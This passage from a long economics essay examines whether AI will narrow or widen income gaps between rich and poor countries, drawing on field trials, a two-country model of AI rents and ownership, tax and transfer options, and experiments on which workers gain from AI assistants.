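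The trial is good evidence that poor farmers can use better information, but weaker evidence that AI can replace scarce experts, because no agricultural adviser in Telangana could have predicted the monsoon 40 days ahead. Farmers would pay very little for the forecast, perhaps because they could hear it from a neighbour. Private firms would therefore struggle to profit from it, and a government or charity would probably have to provide it.

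The example from Bangladesh is closer to the theory, since AI there does part of a specialist's job. The World Bank reports that AI increased the number of patients screened each day for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, by nearly 40 percent. The Bank relies on a 2023 randomised trial by Michael Abramoff and colleagues that measured the productivity of specialist clinics. The gain is large for a service short of specialists, but saving patients' sight also depends on whether those who need treatment get it.

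In Ghana, an AI mathematics tutor called Rori teaches pupils by text message on basic phones. Citing an experiment by Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024), the World Bank reports that two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a full year of learning for about $5 per pupil. That is a large gain from roughly 35 hours of tutoring, but some of it may come from the extra practice, since another hour of mathematics a week would probably have taught the pupils something even without AI.

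Rigorous evidence of this kind is rare. The World Bank cites a review that started with 9,762 studies of AI in health care and found only 17 with causal evidence of effects on health, quality of care or efficiency in places with few resources. Nobody knows whether most of the thousands of AI projects now running in poor countries work.

### When knowledge is not what is missing

A farmer who learns from Nuru that a cassava plant has a virus cannot cure the plant and can only pull it up and replace it with healthy cuttings, which the farmer has to find and pay for. Randomised trials of agricultural advice have often found that farmers learned more and even changed their methods, but that the effects on harvests and profits were inconsistent. Many of these farmers had no credit to buy fertiliser or no market for a larger harvest.

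Telangana may have been an unusually good place to test a forecast because the state government gives farmers 5,000 rupees (about $61) per acre each season before planting and makes it easier for them to borrow. Farmers who received good news could therefore afford to spend 31 percent more. The same forecast might do much less for farmers who have no money to act on it.

Health care has similar limits. About 90 percent of women with breast cancer in the United States survive for five years, compared with about 40 percent in South Africa. In a hypothetical district, 1,000 women develop treatable breast cancer each year, clinics find 200 of the cases, and the hospital has enough drugs and surgeons for 250. If AI raised the number of cases found to 800, the hospital could treat only 50 more women. Earlier diagnosis can make treatment simpler, so the hospital might treat a few more, but most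 of the benefit would require more drugs and surgeons.

The World Bank bases its case on the idea of weak links, which implies that a technology helps most when it adds to whatever is scarcest. By the same reasoning, AI might help very little, since better diagnosis hardly matters if surgeons are the weakest link. The two-country example doesn't capture this problem because it sets σ at 2, so more skilled work always raises output substantially.

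Management is harder to classify, because it is a kind of knowledge. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave Indian textile firms free, hands-on consulting, and productivity rose by 17 percent. The firms evidently lacked something outsiders could teach them. However, most had not adopted the practices the consultants taught on their own, although information about them was freely available. This suggests that written advice from a chatbot would have been less effective than a consultant on the factory floor.

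A trial in Kenya gives similar evidence. An AI assistant on WhatsApp advised small-business owners on stock, customers and marketing. According to the World Bank, it helped only businesses that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. AI that helps only good managers multiplies the skill a country already has, which widens the gap in the two-country example.

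To address bottlenecks, the World Bank wants governments to build the "complements" AI needs, such as electricity, internet connections, local data, education and sound institutions. In the meantime, it wants them to choose tools that work with what people already have. It adds that AI can help countries get more from other scarce inputs. At a hydroelectric plant in Honduras, AI models have identified potential faults before the equipment failed, and similar software can find leaks in water pipes.

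Preventing breakdowns and leaks does relieve a physical shortage, so this is a good answer for infrastructure, but it is less convincing for clinics and farms. Electricity, data and digital skills allow people to use AI, but to act on its advice they need drugs, surgeons, loans and buyers. AI might help attract some of these. A health ministry with a list of 800 diagnosed patients has a stronger reason to buy cancer drugs than one that knows of 200. But when several things are missing at once, supplying one achieves little without the others, so governments and investors have less reason to start.

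None of this refutes the World Bank's argument, which is strongest for the many problems where a diagnosis or advice is enough because the remedy is cheap and available. A mother who learns that her child's symptoms are dangerous can often reach a clinic in time, and a pupil stuck on fractions mainly needs an explanation. A government could look for problems like these before buying AI for anything else.

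### Better lives without higher incomes

AI could narrow the gaps between countries in health and education but have little effect on the gap in income. The Telangana trial had a similar result on a small scale, as households ate better but farm profits did not measurably rise. Vaccines and antibiotics had this effect on a much larger scale in the twentieth century, when life expectancy in many poor countries moved far closer to that of rich countries than incomes did.

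Part of the difference comes from how GDP is measured. Public hospitals and schools don't sell their services at a market price, so statisticians usually value those services at what they cost to provide. If a $5 tutor teaches pupils as much as a far more expensive programme would, the pupils are better off, but measured GDP barely rises.

Better health and schooling should raise incomes over a period of years, because healthy and educated people produce more, but AI could reduce this gain. In the two-country example, turning an unskilled Southern worker into a skilled one adds output at a rate of 8.33 without AI but only 3.82 with it, because AI already does much of the skilled work. The World Bank hopes that AI will both teach children and stand in for scarce professionals, but the more it replaces professionals, the less education will raise wages.

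The World Bank's own growth estimates also give little support to the idea that incomes will converge faster. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. At 4.9 percent, they would grow as much in about eight and a half years as they otherwise would in ten, a welcome gain but far less than a century's progress in a decade. When it published the report, the World Bank (2026) warned that AI could widen the gaps between countries unless governments act.

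The World Bank's growth estimates draw mostly on task-based projections like those of Acemoglu and the OECD, in which an hour of a doctor's work is worth no more where doctors are scarce. They therefore leave out the extra benefit of supplying scarce skills, on which the Bank's case for AI depends. The estimates may understate what poor countries could gain, but the field trials can't show by how much, because there are too few of them and they measure outcomes too far removed from national income.

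## Who owns AI and receives the income from it

The World Bank's argument and the accompanying two-country example both leave out what AI costs. If a Kenyan hospital pays an American company for AI that reads scans, part of what the AI adds to Kenya's output becomes American income. Some economists therefore think the gap between countries depends more on who owns AI than on which workers it helps. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, accepts that AI may narrow pay gaps between workers but warns that the rest of the economy could have to pay a handful of model providers to use it.

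### Wages converge and incomes diverge

*What Will AI Do To Global Inequality?* (2026), an essay from Oliver Kim's newsletter *Global Developments*, develops this argument for rich and poor countries. Vasco Grilo posted it on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, in September 2026. The essay uses the Heckscher-Ohlin model, economists' standard tool for studying how trade affects wages.

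In the model, all countries have the same technology and differ only in their mix of skilled and unskilled workers. Each country exports goods that rely heavily on the kind of worker it has in abundance. Trade then gives each kind of worker the same wage everywhere.

Suppose a software package takes three hours of skilled work and one hour of unskilled work, and sells for $100 in every country. A crate of clothing takes one skilled hour and three unskilled hours, and sells for $60. Competition pushes prices down to the cost of labour, so 3h + u = 100 and h + 3u = 60, where h and u are the skilled and unskilled hourly wages. The only solution is h = $30 and u = $10, so any country that makes both goods must pay those wages, however many skilled workers it has. Average hourly pay is $20 in a North where half the workers are skilled and $12 in a South where a tenth are.

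In the essay's model, AI that replaces skilled workers has the same effect as a large increase in the number of graduates. If it lowers the price of software to $80, the skilled wage falls to $22.50 and the unskilled wage rises to $12.50. Average pay falls to $17.50 in the North and rises to $13.50 in the South, which cuts the ratio between them from 1.67 to 1.30. With unlimited AI, skilled workers would earn no more than unskilled ones, and the wage gap between the two countries would disappear.

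But the owners of models, chips and data centres now earn income from work that professionals used to do. The essay assumes that the North receives 80 percent of these AI rents, which would raise its total income per head relative to the South's even as wages converge. To keep the income ratio from rising, the South would need about two-thirds of the rents, because its share is divided among far more people. The essay puts the South's actual share of AI capital in the low single digits. Even so, the South doesn't become poorer in absolute terms.

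### What the South keeps when it rents AI

The earlier two-country example gives a similar result once AI has a price. Both countries still use 0.5 units of AI per person, and the AI still does skilled work itself. Suppose that the populations are equal, the North owns all the AI, and each country pays a price per unit equal to AI's marginal product there, which is 5.41 in the North and 6.45 in the South.

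With AI, the South produces 6.24, pays 3.22 in rent and keeps 3.01. It had 2.50 without AI, so it still gains from renting. Northern workers earn 4.62, and the ratio of Northern to Southern wage income falls from 1.80 to 1.53. But Northern owners also collect rent of 2.71 from users at home and 3.22 from the South, which brings the North's total income to 10.55, or 3.50 times the South's.

The South keeps only about 14 percent of what AI adds to its output. It keeps this share because owners charge the same price for every unit of AI, although the first units are worth more than the last. If owners could set a different price for each unit, the South would keep almost none of the gain.

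The next table shows the results at other prices when both countries pay the same amount per unit. The final row is an exception because Northern users would not pay 6.45. Their price doesn't affect the North's total, because whatever they pay goes to Northern owners.

| Price the South pays per unit of AI | South's income | North's income | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.24 | 7.33 | 1.17 |
| 1.00 | 5.74 | 7.83 | 1.36 |
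| 2.79 | 4.85 | 8.72 | 1.80 |
| 4.00 | 4.24 | 9.33 | 2.20 |
| 5.41 | 3.53 | 10.04 | 2.84 |
| 6.45 | 3.01 | 10.55 | 3.50 |

The income ratio falls below its original 1.80 only if the price is below about 2.79 per unit, or 43 percent of what an additional unit of AI is worth to the South. The price would have to be below 0.91 to keep the *absolute* gap from growing. These figures are calculated with use fixed at 0.5 units, although both countries would want more at low prices, and they exclude running costs.

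The example also offers a rough test of whether ownership matters more than skill bias. When AI is free, the income ratio is 1.17 if AI does skilled work itself and 2.16 if it only doubles what each skilled worker produces. Renting the first kind of AI at its full marginal product raises the ratio from 1.17 to 3.50, a much larger change. But if owners charge less than about 60 percent of AI's marginal value to the South, the kind of AI matters more than who owns it.

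With equal populations, the South would need 31 percent of the rents to keep the ratio at 1.80. If four-fifths of people live in the South, it would need 65 percent, close to the essay's two-thirds. Since the example has no trade and the essay's model does, the share the South needs seems to depend more on where people live than on how trade works.

### How far to trust the model

The essay acknowledges several weaknesses. Wages for the same work differ between countries, and differences in skills explain only about half of the income gap. AI might complement skilled workers instead of replacing them, which would favour the North even before counting the rents. The model is also static, so countries in it can't accumulate capital, educate more people or move from simple exports to complex ones, which is how countries have caught up in the past.

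Allowing for other causes of poverty makes the effect of ownership smaller. If the South is one-fifth as productive at everything, the income ratio in the two-country example rises from 9.0 to 13.2 when the South rents AI at its marginal product. This 47 percent increase is smaller than the 94 percent before because AI is worth less in a poor economy, so its owners can't charge as much for it there.

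The essay's conclusion also requires AI to sell for well above its cost, which competition might prevent. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), for instance, the owners of computing power keep earning rents only while capacity is scarce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) suggests that AI companies are still charging low prices to win customers quickly. If so, poor countries may eventually pay more than today's prices.

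### Who owns AI now

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI are American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) notes that even second-tier developers, such as Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, are based in wealthy countries. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung supply much of the memory.

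Data centres are similarly concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in a 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15 percent. According to Briefly's *How AI could widen the global economic divide*, Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity and India about 3 percent, though the article is a weak source for exact figures.

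A company's owners may live outside its home country. Foreigners hold roughly a fifth of American shares, and investors outside Taiwan own most of TSMC. At the end of 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank owned about 11 percent of OpenAI. State investment funds from Singapore and Qatar invested in Anthropic that year, and Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Norway's oil fund owns around 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft.

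Most of these holdings move rents from one rich country to another. One exception is the stake that Naspers, a South African media company, holds in the Chinese internet company Tencent, which now develops AI models. Naspers paid $32 million for almost half of Tencent in 2001 and still holds more than a fifth through a subsidiary. Nobody knows precisely how much of the AI industry investors in poor countries own, partly because official statistics often assign shares to the financial centre where they are held, such as Luxembourg or the Cayman Islands, rather than to the final owner's country.

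Even a rich country such as Britain could lose out if the owners of AI are elsewhere. Hanney's *10 things on AI and development* quotes Raoul Ruparel, who imagines the owners in the United States or China and the displaced workers in Britain, India and other countries that import AI or export services.

### Warnings from the UN and the IMF

There was almost no income gap between the world's regions in 1800, but by 1900 the Industrial Revolution had made the industrial powers far richer than everyone else, a split historians call the Great Divergence. *The Next Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), warns that AI could cause another, because rich countries are better prepared to use it and poor countries are more vulnerable to the disruption. The report's argument is mainly about preparedness, but a poor country could solve every problem it identifies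 and still send a large part of its gains abroad as rent to the owners of AI.

IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva gave a similar warning in Singapore in October 2026. She said the AI boom was benefiting China, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and other economies with strong technology sectors but bypassing most others (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*). The following week, the IMF calculated that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of global growth (Fortune, 2026, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*).

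That figure is less striking than it sounds, because the 32 largest economies produce well over four-fifths of world output anyway. The boom so far also consists mostly of spending on data centres and equipment, so it shows who sells hardware but not who will collect rents once AI is widely used. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Georgieva (2026) estimates that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade, but warns that it could also reduce labour income and erode the tax base. The loss of tax revenue would be worse in countries where AI's owners live abroad.

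### Why hosting a data centre is not enough

A foreign company that builds a data centre pays the host country mainly for land and electricity. These payments don't grow when AI becomes more valuable, so hosting a data centre doesn't give the country a stake in the AI industry.

A hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre earns $1.2 billion a year from renting out its computing power. Running constantly, it uses 876 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $61 million at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. If land, local wages and services cost another $20 million, the host country receives about 7 percent of the revenue, and less if its power stations burn imported fuel. If the price of computing power doubles, the owner's revenue doubles but the electricity bill stays the same. The UNDP warns that countries with fragile, fossil-fuelled grids could end up hosting "data farms" that leave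 them with the environmental damage and little of the value.

The host government can tax the data centre's profits, which gives it a stronger claim on the income from AI than a country that only imports AI. Irwin and colleagues count this power among the advantages of countries with large amounts of computing power, but governments often give it up to attract investors. India's 2026 budget, for example, proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Owners can also limit the local tax by leaving the local subsidiary only a small margin over its costs and recording the rest of the profit elsewhere.

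### Buying shares in AI

The most direct remedy is for poor countries to buy part of the AI industry. Growiec and colleagues expect that if AI can do every essential task, computing hardware and robots will become the main bottleneck to growth, and their owners will receive almost all income. They conclude that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are giving everyone a share of this capital or taxing it to pay everyone an income. A country behind the technological frontier would need to own shares in foreign companies to do the same.

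The price of a share already includes the profits that investors expect, so buying AI shares doesn't simply transfer rents to the buyer. A country that pays $1 billion for them gives up $1 billion of something else, and gains from the exchange only if AI turns out to be more profitable than the market expected. But the shares are also a kind of insurance, because they would probably pay most if AI took over work that the country's people now sell abroad, which is when the country would most need the money.

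Few poor countries can afford much of this insurance. A country with a GDP of $100 billion that invested $1 billion a year in shares for ten years, at a real return of 5 percent, would own about $12.6 billion of them. They would bring in about $630 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the country's original GDP. Many low-income governments are already choosing between public services and debt payments, and borrowing at high interest to buy shares would be reckless. Georgieva also warns that if the AI boom collapses, foreign shareholders will take part of the losses.

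Ordinary investors may be unable to buy some of the best investments. The economist Philip Trammell points out that a growing share of returns goes to private companies, especially AI start-ups, which these investors can't buy into. Sovereign funds from the Gulf and Singapore can, because they invest billions at a time.

### Finding a place in the supply chain

A country can also earn rents by making something that AI companies can't easily get elsewhere. Samsung's operating profit in the first quarter of 2026 was $38 billion, more than eight times that of a year earlier, and 94 percent of it came from chips, according to a report quoted in *Weekend reading links* (gulzar05, 2026). South Korea was much poorer when Samsung began making memory chips, but the company needed decades of investment to reach this position.

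The World Bank sees openings for developing countries in parts of the AI supply chain, including minerals. It reports that their exports and start-up activity are growing as the chain expands, but that only a few firms capture the value. Labelling data for AI models is the clearest example of a poor position in the chain. It pays as little as $2 an hour because workers in dozens of countries can do it and buyers can easily move from one country to another. Mine owners have more bargaining power, but their buyers can often find another source or use less of the mineral.

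The UNDP proposes that neighbouring countries share computing power, data and basic models as regional public goods, such as a common cloud for AI research in Southeast Asia or models for South Asian languages. Joint ownership would keep some of the income in the region and give its governments more leverage with suppliers. The countries would still have to buy the chips, so Nvidia and TSMC would still earn income from them.

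### Taxing AI where people use it

Taxes could return some of the rent without anyone having to buy shares. Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the fragments of text that AI companies process and bill for. The country where the customer uses the AI would receive the money, even if the model runs in Virginia. This avoids a weakness of profit taxes, which multinationals can reduce by moving their patents and software to subsidiaries in low-tax countries.

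To stop companies from under-reporting, the cloud provider that runs the model would check how many tokens customers used. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings. A poor country has no obvious way to compel a foreign cloud provider to do any of this. It could start with a simpler value-added tax, which many countries already collect from foreign software and streaming companies.

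Who bears the tax depends on whether AI sellers earn rents. If competition has already pushed the price of AI down to its cost, sellers will pass the tax on, and the poor country will mostly be taxing its own users. In the two-country example, sellers already charge as much as the last unit of AI is worth, so they would have to absorb the tax to keep the South using as much AI. A 10 percent tax on the South's payments would then lower the income ratio from 3.50 to 3.07. Returning the ratio to 1.80 would take a tax of about 57 percent.

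Irwin and colleagues would also tax only final consumption, not AI that one business sells to another. This avoids discouraging firms from using AI, but it leaves out much of the spending that a poor country might want to tax. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so they suggest different rates for different languages to avoid penalising some speakers.

The countries that own AI may veto such taxes, a risk that Irwin and colleagues discuss. There are recent precedents. India dropped its 6 percent levy on online advertising in April 2025 amid American trade pressure. Two months later, Canada withdrew its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small, poor country would have much less bargaining power than either.

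Domestic ownership of AI makes the owner easier to tax but can increase inequality within the country. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds higher inequality under domestic than foreign ownership, because the licence fees stay in the country and make the owner richer than everyone else. In the simulation, a 5 percent wealth tax brings inequality back down to about the level under foreign ownership, and the government can collect the tax because the owner lives there.

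### Transfers from rich countries

Finally, countries that own AI could share the income voluntarily. In the two-country example, the North would have to give up 17 percent of its income to bring the ratio back to 1.80, and it would still be almost twice as rich as before AI. By comparison, rich donor countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in aid in 2024, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7 percent.

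Large and lasting transfers from rich countries to poor ones have little precedent, as The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out. Voters in a rich democracy can demand a share of AI's profits from their own government, but people in poor countries can't vote there. Trammell argues that under full automation, a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous. Such a tax would need the agreement of the countries where most owners live, and it would help poor countries only if those countries also sent some of the revenue abroad.

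## Which workers AI helps and which it replaces

Poor countries would need taxes and transfers less if AI itself narrowed the income gap. In the two-country example, cheap AI narrows the gap when it does skilled work itself, but widens it when it only makes existing professionals more productive. Economists have run many experiments on which workers AI helps, and most of the best-known ones suggest that it favours the less skilled. But these experiments measure something much narrower than AI's effect on whole countries.

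### Where weaker workers gain most

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company. The agents answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat, and about 89 percent of them worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. Starting in late 2020, the company gave 1,636 of the agents an assistant, built on a GPT language model, that suggested replies during chats. Agents received it at different times because training places were limited, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare those who had it with those who did not have it yet.

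Customer support agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour with an AI assistant. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30 percent, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. This is probably because the developer trained the model on past chats and marked which ones came from top performers, so its suggestions spread their methods to other agents. Agents also learned from the assistant, since they still did better during software outages than they had before using it. Their English improved too, especially among agents outside the United States.

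Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a randomised experiment with a similar assistant. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents with the lowest customer ratings gained most. Ratings for the top fifth fell, and more of their customers came back within three days with the same problem. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and the best agents spent longer away from each customer when they used AI. Across all agents, ratings rose but customers returned just as often, so the assistant made the service more pleasant but didn't solve more problems.

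These studies compare people hired by one employer for the same job, which limits how much their education can differ. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, therefore recruited 1,174 people aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, outside any firm. The less educated group had finished high school but less than half of a further degree, and the more educated group had finished more than half. Everyone read an email from an imaginary boss, used several documents to work out what was going wrong in the business, and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group's score without AI set to zero.

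| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

AI closed about 75 percent of the gap between more and less educated people. Less educated people with AI also did much better than more educated people without it. But unequal access could widen the gap. The gap between more educated people with AI and less educated people without it is 1.38, two and a half times the original gap.

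Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without AI. Less educated people who had used AI earlier did 0.17 standard deviations better than those who had not, so they had learned something. But among those who had used AI, the more educated again did better, by 0.20 standard deviations.

Even the less educated group had finished high school and could use a computer, unlike most adults in many low-income countries. The experiment therefore can't show whether AI would help a farmer who left school at 12 as much as it helped this group.

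### Where stronger people gain most

The Kenyan trial that the World Bank cites had a different result. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses, from fast-food shops to poultry farms. They gave a random group unlimited use of a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide. Over the next two months, average revenue and profits were about the same in both groups. However, owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10 percent worse with the adviser than with the guide, while those above the median did about 15 percent better, though the evidence for this gain is weaker than the evidence for the loss.

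In the published version of their paper, Otis and colleagues conclude that weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different parts of it to act on. They had first thought that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems. An adviser might suggest lower prices, more advertising and a new product, and the owner has to know which suits the shop. Formal education was evidently not enough to make that choice well, because the median owner in the trial had a college degree.

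Stronger pupils also gained most in a trial in Sierra Leone, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026). The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. Half of the classes used Gemini in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device while the teacher led the lesson, and Gemini mostly asked guiding questions instead of giving answers.

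Average scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress in comparable countries, although the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. The effect was about 0.2 larger for each standard deviation of a pupil's initial mathematics skill. A pupil one standard deviation above the average would therefore gain about 0.45, and a pupil one below it only about 0.06. Google suspects that the weaker pupils gained less because of their motivation, reading ability and digital skills.

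In a six-week World Bank trial in Nigeria, pupils who used an AI tutor with a teacher's support outperformed their peers in English, according to Marginal Revolution's *More on the AI virtual tutor* (2025). Martín De Simone and colleagues report in their working paper that the largest gains went to girls and to pupils who were already doing well.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that beginners in a school programming course gained more from a personalised AI tutor than pupils who already knew some Python, though the difference was only marginally significant.

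AI tutoring does not always work. *One Click Away* (2026), a two-year experiment in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, found that pupils seldom used the AI tutor and made small gains, similar to those from the same exercises without AI. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts this study with one in which an AI assistant lowered college students' grades.

AI can narrow the gap between countries while widening the gap within a classroom. If it raises test scores by 0.26 standard deviations in Sierra Leone and by almost nothing in Tennessee, Sierra Leone moves closer to Tennessee even though its best pupils pull further ahead of their classmates. The trials used different tests and lessons, so this comparison is only suggestive, but an AI tutor probably helps more where qualified teachers are scarce.

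### Why the results differ

In customer support and in the Argentine task, the text AI writes is most of what the employer wants, so a weak worker can send it almost unchanged and get most of the benefit. In Kenya, the AI's advice was useful only if the business owner acted on the right part of it. In a classroom, the aim is for the pupil to learn, and a pupil who copies an answer may learn nothing.

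Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, show how much AI's effect on learning depends on how people use it. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let some of them use AI. A week later, without AI, those who had been allowed to use it scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a test. The advantage lasted for students who had asked AI to explain things but faded for those who had let it write the essay. Students chose how to use AI, though, so these last two groups may have differed in other ways.

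Stronger students may use AI more effectively. In an experiment with 318 university students, those from higher-ranked universities and those with more prior knowledge did better with AI. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) attributes much of this advantage to habits such as trying a problem alone first and checking AI's answers. In Argentina, too, the more educated participants wrote more detailed requests.

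In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) conclude from a small number of studies that AI coaching can be particularly effective for less experienced and lower-rated human tutors. Tutoring is closer to the customer-support case because a tutor can use a suggestion as soon as it appears.

Whether a worker gains also depends on the job. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models AI as a co-worker that the worker has to supervise. AI helps if it does the part of the job that is holding the worker back and the time it saves is worth more than the time spent supervising it. A programmer who writes code slowly but spots errors quickly would gain a lot, while one with the opposite strengths might gain nothing. This could explain why studies of programmers conflict. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments in which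 less experienced programmers gained most, and a study of more than 160,000 programmers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

The gap between the same workers can also narrow and then widen as AI improves. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, show this with a job made up of two tasks, only one of which AI can do. Suppose a consultant has to draft a report and then discuss it with the client. A junior consultant needs six hours for the draft and three for the discussion, while a senior consultant needs three hours and two.

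| Time to produce a draft with AI | Junior's total hours | Senior's total hours | Senior's advantage in reports per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 9 | 5 | 80% |
| 3 hours | 6 | 5 | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 3.5 | 2.5 | 40% |

The first AI system writes as quickly as the senior consultant, so it helps only the junior. The better system helps both, and the remaining difference between them comes entirely from the discussion, which the senior handles better. Many of the experiments that found AI narrows the gap between workers used systems like the first one. If the people who are good at the tasks AI does are also good at the tasks it can't do, better systems could widen that gap.

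### Augmentation, automation and simplification

Experiments hold the job fixed, but wages also depend on who can move into it. Althoff and Reichardt (2025), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, built a model of the American labour market in which people choose occupations, learn on the job and compete with each other. In a task that people still do, a worker's output is:

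output = time × γ × f(h, r)

Here h is the worker's skills, r is the skill the task requires, and f measures how well the two match. AI can raise γ, which makes everyone more productive at the task (augmentation). It can do the task without people, who then spend their time on the rest of the job (automation). Or it can lower r, so that less skilled people can do the task well (simplification).

A simple example shows why simplification matters most for inequality. Suppose a task requires a skill level of 8, and a worker at level 4 produces half as much as a fully qualified one. If AI augments both workers' output by 20 percent, their relative productivity stays the same. If AI instead simplifies the task so that it requires only level 5, the less skilled worker reaches 80 percent of full output, a gain of 60 percent, while the qualified worker gains nothing. Employers can then hire from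 a much larger pool of people, and the competition lowers the qualified worker's pay.

Althoff and Reichardt estimate that generative AI will raise average wages by 24 percent, with wages in the bottom half of the distribution rising by more than 40 percent and those at the top hardly changing. Simplification accounts for all of the fall in inequality, because the gains from augmentation and automation are spread fairly evenly. In their estimates, architects, engineers and executives earn less even though more people do these jobs, and mathematics is the only skill that becomes more valuable.

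Simplification also makes it easier for employers to substitute one group of workers for another. If simplification is as strong as Althoff and Reichardt think, older estimates of σ are probably too low for AI.

The size of the effect is much less certain than the mechanism. Althoff and Reichardt asked language models how AI would change each task, and checked a sample of the answers against experts and experiments. They believe about 8 percent of the long-run change had appeared in American wages and employment by mid-2025, so most of the prediction is untested.

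The model's estimates of how skills affect wages also come from a survey of Americans who were between 14 and 22 years old in 1979. Less skilled workers in the model gain because they can compete for office and professional jobs, which are plentiful in the United States. Countries where most people farm their own land or run a market stall have far fewer of these jobs. But more people in those countries lack the skills the jobs used to require, so simplifying the jobs could help a larger share of the population if the jobs existed. American data can't show which effect is larger.

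AI could reduce inequality among Americans and still widen the gap between countries. If it raised average wages by 24 percent in the United States and by 5 percent in Kenya, the gap between the two would widen, no matter how much the American skill premium shrank.

### Employment and pay since ChatGPT

In most experiments, novices and experts do the same tasks, and AI helps novices more. But in firms, they often do different work. A new lawyer drafts memos while a partner advises clients, and AI is better at drafting memos than at advising clients. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that because of this division of work, AI could hurt junior staff even if it helps them most at any given task.

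There is some evidence that firms are hiring fewer of the junior workers whom AI assistants help most. Seyed Hosseini and Lichtinger compared American firms that adopted generative AI with those that did not, and found that junior employment fell sharply in the adopting firms while senior employment was largely unaffected. The adopting firms mainly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing those they had. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen estimated in 2025 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations.

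AI may not explain all of this decline. Interest rates rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tried to control for this by comparing occupations within the same firm, but these shocks could still have affected junior programmers more than other staff. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. Their study covers whole occupations and an early period, so it does not rule out a later fall in junior hiring.

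Evidence from outside rich countries is scarcer. In *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed about five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They asked five language models to rate each occupation's exposure to generative AI, then averaged the ratings by neighbourhood. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay fell by about 14 percent relative to other neighbourhoods for each standard deviation of exposure. Pay also rose less with exposure where workers were more educated. He, Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI is reducing the value of skilled work, contrary to the usual theory of skill bias.

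The timing makes the full estimate hard to believe. Pay in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, when the government was tightening its regulation of technology companies, though He and colleagues control for this. They estimate a fall of 17.5 percent in 2023, but OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and Chinese companies opened their main chatbots to the general public only that August. In 2024, when many more people were using AI, the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. AI may be lowering skilled pay in Beijing, but probably by less than the 2023 estimate. The study compares parts of one city, so it can't show whether Chinese wages are catching up with American ones.

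### From jobs to countries

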